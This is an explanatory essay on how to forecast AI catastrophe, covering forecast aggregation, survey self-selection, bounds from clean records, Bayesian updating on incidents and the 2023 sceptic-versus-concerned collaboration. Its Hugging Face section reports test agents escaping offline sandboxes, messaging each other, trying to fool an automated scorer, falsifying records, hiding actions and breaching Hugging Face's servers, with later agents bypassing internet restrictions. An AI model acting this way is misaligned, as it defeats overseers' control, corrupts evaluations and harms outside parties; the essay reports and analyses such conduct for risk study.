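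It is doubtful how far this result applies to AI. Several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, and borders had moved many times, so forecasters had past cases to learn from. The scores also depended on a few large events. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had obtained a bomb before 2022, but it disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war before then. Even 25 years of forecasts are therefore weak evidence of who judges the worst outcomes best.

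### How groups of forecasts become one number

Because organisers cannot pick out the best judges, they usually combine everyone's answers. On the 38 scored questions, the median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Combining forecasts works because some people guess too high and others too low. It does not remove an error that everyone shares, and when the answers differ by many orders of magnitude, the result depends heavily on the formula used to combine them.

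The main ways to combine forecasts are the median (the middle answer), the ordinary mean, and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n answers). Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and exactly 0%. The table shows the group's figure under each formula, depending on how the organisers treat the zero.

| Treatment of the 0% answer | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
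|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Leave it out | 0.55% | 2.8% | 0.32% |
| Replace it with 1 in a million | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Replace it with 1 in a quadrillion | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.001% |

The most worried forecaster's answer accounts for 90% of the mean, and the least worried forecaster can make the geometric mean as low as he likes by answering closer to zero. A single extreme answer has little effect on the median, but the median also doesn't reflect how far apart the answers are. It would stay the same if the forecaster who answered 10% had answered 90%.

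A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), takes the geometric mean, and converts the result back to a probability. The result differs little from the geometric mean of the probabilities when they are all small, but when some are large, using odds ensures that the probabilities of an event and its absence still add up to 100%. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 90%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 9.5% for the disaster and 31.5% for its absence, which adds up to only 41%. Using odds gives 23% and 77%.

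The tournament's forecasts differed enormously, and some were zero. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) pooled the participants' forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and converted each to a yearly risk, assuming the risk was the same every year. Seven of the 163 forecasts were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo excluded the zeros because nobody can be completely certain that humanity will survive, though he supposes these forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically low.

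| Way of combining the other forecasts | Yearly risk | The same risk over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | About 9% |
| Median | 0.013% | About 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | About 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | About 0.4% |

The 9% figure is somewhat higher than the mean of the original forecasts, because averaging the yearly risks gives extra weight to the highest ones. Even so, the same answers could produce a headline figure of 0.4% or one many times as high.

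The best formula for combining forecasts depends on why people disagree. If each forecaster has a different theory and one of them is right, but nobody knows which, the mean is the natural choice. If they are all estimating the same risk, with random errors that multiply their estimates up or down, a geometric mean makes more sense. Disagreement about AI seems closer to the first case, which favours the mean, but the result then depends almost entirely on how many highly worried people the organisers happened to invite.

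The choice of formula still matters less than the choice of forecaster. Grilo found that the highest and lowest of these combined figures differ by a factor of about 22. The 95th-percentile forecast of yearly risk is 489,000 times the 5th-percentile one. Over 78 years, those forecasts imply risks of 37% and about one in a million. Forecasters within each group also differ by more than the gap between the groups' medians. Among the superforecasters alone, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, so a reader who sees only "superforecasters, 0.38%" could wrongly assume that they agreed.

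### Who chooses to answer

No formula can correct for people who were never asked or did not reply. The Harvard poll by Kestin and Soares is an extreme case, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, 129 answered before the talk and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match 89 who did both. Among those 89, the median probability given for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50% before Soares spoke, ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023, and 70% afterwards.

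Part of that gap arises because the Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", and they answered more than two years later. Another survey item is better evidence of self-selection because its wording matched earlier polls exactly. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than 50 points between the attendees and students at the same university.

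The 70% therefore can't be taken as the view of informed people in general, and Kestin and Soares themselves warn of self-selection. The change during the evening is more informative than the final level, but it was smaller than it looks from the medians. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the researchers recorded as 50% and 70%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the attendees did not change their answer.

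The ranges would have hidden any disagreement about probabilities below 5%. The lowest range was "under 5%", which the researchers counted as 2.5% when they calculated the average. If someone thought the chance was one in a million, their answer would have been counted as 25,000 times higher. This hardly matters for an audience with a median of 50%, but the same form would be useless for a group of superforecasters.

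### Testing people on very small probabilities

The tournament's designers expected many of these problems. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. They wanted response options that let people express very small differences, scoring rules that reward them for doing so, and training in judging probabilities below 1%.

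Karger and colleagues' main substitute for outcomes was reciprocal scoring, which the tournament went on to use. In the version they describe, separate teams predict each other's median forecast, so people learn within days how well they predicted another team's forecast for 25 years ahead. Karger and colleagues would trust these scores only where they have been shown to reduce random variation or bias, or to help predict real events. Because teams might collude or settle on an easy guess, the researchers also propose rules meant to make honest effort the best strategy. But no such rule protects against a shared mistake. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and both teams sincerely believe it is 3%, they can still predict each other perfectly.

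In 2023 the institute planned to test directly how well forecasters judge small probabilities. Morris describes a long-known tendency to ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it and then give it too much weight. If people do this, any survey about extinction may raise the estimates it is meant to measure. The institute wanted to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves, and to try asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning.

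Readers of the plan suggested further checks, such as showing people what their answers imply. If someone gives a 1% chance of extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics, the organisers could ask whether they believe natural pandemics account for 80% of the danger. Grilo proposed asking about several death tolls between a tenth of humanity and nearly everyone. He suspects that many people asked about extinction picture 99% to 99.99% of humanity dying. Even 99.99% would leave about 800,000 survivors, 160 times the tournament's threshold of 5,000. If he is right, the published figures are higher than the chance these forecasters would give to extinction as the tournament defines it.

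Such checks can expose careless answers, but a person can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong by a factor of 100. The institute's other idea was to have people forecast events in simulated worlds. A researcher could run a simulated epidemic a million times, find that it wipes out the population in 200 runs, and see whether forecasters who know only the rules say 0.02% or 2%. Good results would show that some people can estimate such small probabilities when they know the rules. They would be weaker evidence about AI forecasts, because people disagree about what the rules are.

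In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its accuracy results, it still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work. It does not appear to have published any findings from those methods since.

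## What counts as evidence for an event that has never happened

Since nobody can yet show which forecasters judge rare events well, readers have to weigh the evidence about an AI catastrophe themselves. With no past catastrophes to count, people on both sides argue from the fact that none has happened so far, from theories about how AI works, and from smaller incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

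### What a clean record rules out

If an event has a chance p of happening in each trial, the chance that n trials pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate of an event that has not happened in n trials. If 1,500 patients take a new drug and none has liver failure, doctors can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3/1,500, or 1 in 500, but they can't conclude that it is below 1 in 10,000.

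Unlike Laplace's rule, the bound doesn't require an assumption about how likely each rate was beforehand. But it gives only an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate. The table treats each year as a trial and uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too high when n is small.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual risk not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
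| 300 | 1% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so capable AI has been in wide use for about four years. Four years without a catastrophe are enough to rule out only an annual risk above 53%. A constant annual risk of 0.14% adds up to about 10% by 2100, and ruling out that annual risk would take about 2,100 years without a catastrophe.

Counting smaller trials doesn't help. Suppose people have had a trillion conversations with AI systems and none has caused a catastrophe. The upper bound is then three in a trillion per conversation, and at that rate the next trillion conversations would have a 95% chance of causing one. The bound also assumes that the trials are alike, but a catastrophe is most likely to come from systems more capable than any in the record.

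### What survivors can observe

A record of survival has a further weakness, because people can only examine it if they survived. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this affected the safety case for a particle accelerator. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still there. In 2005, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed.

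If the collisions had destroyed 990 of the 1,000 inhabited planets in a universe, people on the remaining ten would see the same disaster-free record as people in a universe where the collisions were harmless and all 1,000 planets survived. They could not tell from their own planet's survival which universe they lived in. Some philosophers think that being alive is still evidence for the universe with more survivors, and that here it favours the one with harmless collisions by 100 to 1, but others reject this.

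Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than the Earth. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. By then the accelerator had been running for five years based on a flawed safety argument.

Humanity's 300,000-year survival is weaker evidence of a low extinction risk than it seems, because no one would be alive to observe an extinction. This survivorship bias matters much less for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people would be alive to record it. It also makes little difference to the evidence from the past four years, because so short a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence of low risk anyway.

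### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

People can also argue for a low probability from theory. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The reader's estimate should then be about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the report's. The chance of disaster if the report is sound is too small to affect this total. In Ord and colleagues' example, both chances are 1 in 1,000, so the result is about one in a million.

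Assuming a 1% chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Even a correct calculation can give the wrong answer if its model leaves out something important. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

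Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. One analysis of the accelerator put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a much lower figure for a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which must be vastly smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning.

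The formula's weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. Critics also say the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply, as some people do to Pascal's mugger, that such far-fetched dangers cancel out. That reply does not apply to AI, because researchers have described in some detail how a catastrophe might happen.

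The formula makes extremely low estimates of AI risk hard to defend. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030, but sees a 1% chance that the reasons for it are mistaken, has to believe that the risk would be below 1 in 10,000 if those reasons are mistaken. Higher estimates barely change, because adding 1 in 10,000 to an estimate of 1% gives 1.01%. Estimates close to 100% are hard to defend for the same reason as extremely low ones. If an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, and someone sees a 20% chance that it is flawed and a 5% risk if it is, their estimate should be about 80%.

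A forecaster who has already allowed for being wrong should not apply the formula a second time. Finding several independent arguments gives better protection. If three arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of failing and share no assumptions, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. The usual reasons for optimism about AI are less independent. If AI began to automate AI research, it could undermine both the expectation that progress will be slow and the expectation that people will have time to correct mistakes.

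### How much an incident should change a forecast

Smaller events can be evidence about a disaster that has not happened yet. The American space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Those flights ruled out only a failure rate above about 12%, but several boosters had come back with damaged seals, which some engineers took as a warning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their situation with the debate about AI, where there are no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' judgement.

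Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident in a dangerous world ÷ chance of it in a safe world)

A dangerous world here means one in which AI will cause a catastrophe. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If an incident has a 60% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 20% chance in a safe one, the ratio is 3. Someone who starts with a 1% probability that the world is dangerous has odds of 1 to 99, which the incident raises to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Someone who starts at 0.1% ends at about 0.3%. Both estimates roughly triple, so they still differ by a factor of about ten.

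| Starting estimate | After a quiet period (ratio ½) | After an incident with ratio 3 | After an incident with ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 25% | 53% |

A person who starts at 1% would need five independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, to go above 50%, and a person who starts at 0.1% would need seven. Incidents with the same cause provide less evidence than independent ones.

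If an incident raises an estimate of the danger, a period without incidents has to lower it. In the example, the chance of no incident is 40% in a dangerous world and 80% in a safe one, so a quiet period should halve the odds that the world is dangerous. A person who grows more worried after each incident but never less worried in between is making a mistake.

Carlsmith adds an exception to the idea that people who think doom unlikely should expect to become calmer. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will soon build artificial general intelligence, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if they do. Their overall estimate of the risk is 4%, but it will probably rise to 5% when the technology arrives. He also says a person can predictably become only so much more worried. Someone now at 1%, for example, should see at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10%, because otherwise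 their current estimate is too low.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's servers.

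METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for answers online, but agrees that many kept going to satisfy the scorer. The agents had misunderstood the scorer and gained nothing from the break-in.

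OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, became much more worried. She had expected a few separate escapes but found agents that took risks for one another and experimented with falsifying their own records. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. The figure describes how far the behaviour has come, not the probability of a takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could later lead to a takeover.

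Others consider it mainly evidence about OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf told a programme featured in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering could have prevented the breach, and that talk of autonomous machines helps the company escape responsibility. The law professor Kate Klonick similarly argues that OpenAI turned off its own safeguards and set up its containment badly, but in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) she grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, since they had warned of this kind of event for years. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the test measured the most the models could do rather than how they normally behave.

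OpenAI's later tests partly support this view. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. But missing safeguards don't explain everything, because OpenAI also found that forbidden communication and attempts to probe its systems had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved. According to CyberScoop's report on the findings, the behaviour began more than two months before the breach.

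The likelihood ratio depends on which of these facts a person treats as the evidence. If almost any capable agents would cheat when given impossible tasks and few safeguards, the breach is about equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, so the ratio is close to 1. If agents in a safe world would usually have stopped and reported that the tasks were impossible, the ratio is much higher. Some agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical, but of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined it.

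Klonick's explanation, carelessness, could also raise a person's estimate of the risk, because a catastrophe is more likely if companies neglect basic precautions. The increase would be smaller if companies can fix the problem cheaply.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the breach could also make people less worried. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), he notes that it came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, but that Chinese cyber-defence seemed to work well and nobody was harmed, as far as anyone could tell. He calls the net effect "indeterminate". Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the Chinese model only helped analyse the attack after it had succeeded, and did not identify the culprit.

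He also disagrees with Cowen that the lack of harm is reassuring, since the first rain of a hurricane is light and the first symptom of cancer may be a mild cough. By Bayes' rule, he is right that a harmless first incident should change the estimate very little, but it should still lower it slightly. Suppose a first incident has a 90% chance of being harmless in a dangerous world and a 99% chance in a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.91, so a harmless incident would lower the probability of a dangerous world from 3% to about 2.7%.

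Alexander barely changed his mind after the breach because he had expected something like it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he describes it as the natural result of two "priced-in" facts, that AI systems cheat on tests and that they have become very good at hacking. The people who were most worried beforehand may react least. Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if AI agents will break serious rules to complete a task, and 0.1% if they won't.

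| | Sceptic | Worried observer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that agents will break serious rules, before the breach | 20% | 99% |
| The same chance after it | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Risk of catastrophe before | 1.1% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe after | 4.5% | 5% |

The sceptic's estimate quadruples and the observer's hardly changes, so the breach nearly ends their disagreement. It would not narrow the disagreement between two people who already agreed that agents break rules but disagreed about whether this leads to catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% even if agents break rules could accept every finding of the investigation without raising their estimate above 0.5%.

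Further investigation could narrow the range of reasonable ratios. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants to know after such events, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes address that cause. Wijk and colleagues could not answer all these questions in six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Agents had also disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

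Outsiders also learn only about incidents that someone detects and reveals. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Cotra warns that future agents may hide their tracks better. If they do, years without a visible incident will be weaker evidence of safety, because such years would be almost as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

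### From a measured ability to an epidemic

Researchers can use smaller events more systematically if they decide in advance what each one would mean. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how that chance would change if language models acquired certain abilities.

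*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Researchers later found that an existing model had already matched the virologists. An expert who stood by the conditional forecast therefore had a reason to raise the estimate without waiting for an epidemic.

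Forecasters would have learned very little by waiting. Ten years without such an epidemic would favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by only about 1.13 to 1. Ruling out 1.5% would take about 200 years without one, while a test of a model's abilities can be finished in weeks.

But the 1.5% is still a judgement that nobody has checked. It also doesn't show that the tested ability itself causes the extra risk, because experts may have reasoned that a model able to match virologists on a test would probably be good at other dangerous tasks too. And a written test may be a poor guide to whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory.

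A later randomised trial measured practical skill more directly, by testing whether access to language models improves people's laboratory work. The research group Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial in August 2025. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Participants' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, which had not happened in the 2022 tournament's debate about extinction.

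Forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory skill, the chance of an outbreak would only double. That would be the result if a quarter of the risk rose in proportion to skill and the rest stayed the same. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, so even a large effect in such a trial would be limited evidence about epidemics.

Forecasters can also calculate the risk from a test result instead of asking a panel to estimate it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also had a significant effect in a study of attack planning, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the extra 0.5 percentage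 points implies an average epidemic of about two million deaths, so the result depends as much on that assumption as on the effect of AI. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, all with high uncertainty, but their agreement is only modest support because they were reviewing the report's estimate.

### From test samples to millions of users

Developers face a similar problem with behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests. If a model answers 1,000 test questions without doing anything dangerous, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Over a billion questions, that could mean three million failures. Even if normal safeguards cut the share of runs in which an agent attacks other systems from 1% to 0.01%, a million runs a day would still include about 100 attacks.

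*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to get more information from the same tests. It estimates how likely each question was to produce a bad answer, called the question's elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can often calculate the chance of a particular answer even if the model never gives it during the test.

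"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" uses extreme value theory, which Taleb recommends, to predict how the risk from the worst question grows as a model is asked more questions. The worst question is the one most likely to make the model produce dangerous instructions. In an invented example, that likelihood is 1 in 10 million for the worst of 100 questions, 1 in a million for the worst of 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 for the worst of 10,000. If the pattern continues, it will be 1 in 100 for the worst of 10 million. A developer could make this forecast from 10,000 tests, even though the model would almost certainly not produce the instructions in any of them. In the paper's experiments, such forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as had been tested.

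The method fails if the pattern changes beyond the tested range, or if real users ask kinds of questions that the test didn't include. Jones and his co-authors acknowledge that they could still test how well the statistical curve fits in each case, check whether their questions represent the extremes, and add margins of uncertainty to the forecasts. They suggest using past conversations or a small public trial to make the questions more realistic. Developers could also track the behaviour's highest probability while people use the model, and intervene before it becomes likely.

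None of this would help much when one failure makes the next more likely. The July breach began with a few agents looking for a way to cheat, and their messages gave hundreds of others a reason and a method to join in. A forecast based on testing agents one at a time could not have predicted how they would respond to those messages.

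## Assumptions that take catastrophe out of the forecast

People can study the same incidents and test results and still give probabilities of an AI catastrophe that differ more than a hundredfold. This is partly because they assume different things about how AI systems will behave and how people will respond. For example, someone who is sure that warnings will come in time can expect very powerful AI and still give catastrophe almost no chance. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together to try to find out which assumptions matter most.

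### Why eight weeks of discussion changed so little

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to identify the sources of their disagreement. The 11 sceptics had all put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The two groups debated on an online forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarise an opponent's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

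The organisers defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A prosperous world under permanent AI control would not have counted.

| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
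|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. So even this small convergence was partly a response to events outside the project.

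Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap. At the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written itself. The groups did disagree about what counts as good evidence. Concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

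A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggests that this difference arises because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come. Another commenter replies that having to give explanations does not make them any more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

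### What the best short-term question would settle

The organisers also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. They and the participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

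The table shows the forecasts of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the pair with the median result on this question among all 121 possible pairs.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22%, using the geometric mean of odds. The expected gap is then about 21.6 points (0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2), roughly one point less than now. On the researchers' measure, which uses logarithmic scores, resolving the question would remove just over 5% of the disagreement.

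The gap would narrow only if evaluators did not find the abilities. If they did, both people's estimates would rise, but the concerned participant's would rise much further. She expects no change in her estimate on average, because the two possible revisions cancel out when weighted by her own 31.5% probability that evaluators will find the abilities. The expected narrowing therefore depends on the sceptic being at least partly right that the finding is unlikely.

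Several surprises together might change forecasts more than any single one, but the organisers did not ask about combinations. Some answers were also unstable. Concerned participants first said that two AI incidents with rising death tolls would raise their median risk estimate to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question instead of ten minutes, the figure was 17%.

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Presumably, participants expected the researchers to have good reasons for changing their minds only if they already trusted the researchers' reasoning.

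### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
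| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The figures are medians of separate answers, so the periods do not add up to the totals. The sceptics, despite their 0.1% forecast, saw a 7.6% chance of serious harm from AI before 2100, almost all of it from outcomes short of extinction or permanent collapse. They also thought a large fall in wellbeing caused by people misusing AI was more likely by 2100 than the concerned group did (4% against 2%).

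The groups disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100. The concerned participants put the chance at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Both groups gave nearly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important cognitive work by 2100, so the sceptics needed reasons to expect people to stay in charge for centuries after that.

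### AI stays a tool

One assumption is that AI will remain a tool, with no goals or drives of its own. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found that 37% expected this of future AI systems, while 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. People who held these beliefs also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks.

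Some sceptics in the 2023 project argued that a language model only models language and has no plans. OpenAI's agents provided evidence against this in July 2026, when they took forbidden steps to reach a goal by breaking into Hugging Face. The breach makes it hard to argue that AI agents only do as they are told. It is weaker evidence that AI agents will form lasting goals of their own, because these agents were trying to complete a task OpenAI had set.

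Some sceptical participants did not make this assumption. They expected AI systems to act as agents, but thought human institutions, other AI systems or values learned from human data would keep them in check.

### Dangerous systems will not be built or deployed

Some sceptics thought that AI capable of causing extinction would require new scientific breakthroughs or much better robots. Others expected people to develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision not to. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

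The chance that people build powerful AI but don't use it widely can explain only a small part of the sceptics' low estimates. If powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of arriving without wide use, the chance that it arrives and people use it widely is still about 70%. The drop from 90% to 70% lowers the risk by less than a quarter, while the groups' final estimates differed by a factor of about 170.

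Companies sometimes hold systems back. Anthropic initially withheld its Mythos model, and some panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. But the company had released Mythos 5 by 12 June, so restraint may only delay deployment. A system can also do harm before it is on sale, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did while they were still taking part in a test.

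### Warnings will come in time and people will act on them

Sceptics in the 2023 project expected dangers to become visible before they became critical, and people to respond. One wrote that humans have a stronger collective sense of self-preservation than the concerned group believed. Yet the median sceptic gave only a 10% chance that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median concerned participant gave 80%. The sceptics apparently relied on people to react once a danger appeared, rather than on early laws.

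A partial test came on 12 June 2026, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This showed that a government could act quickly against particular systems, but the government used an export-control order and acted only after the models' release. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel about restrictions on a system's first public release, so the order did not count. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would impose such a restriction on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

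OpenAI responded to the July breach by pausing part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

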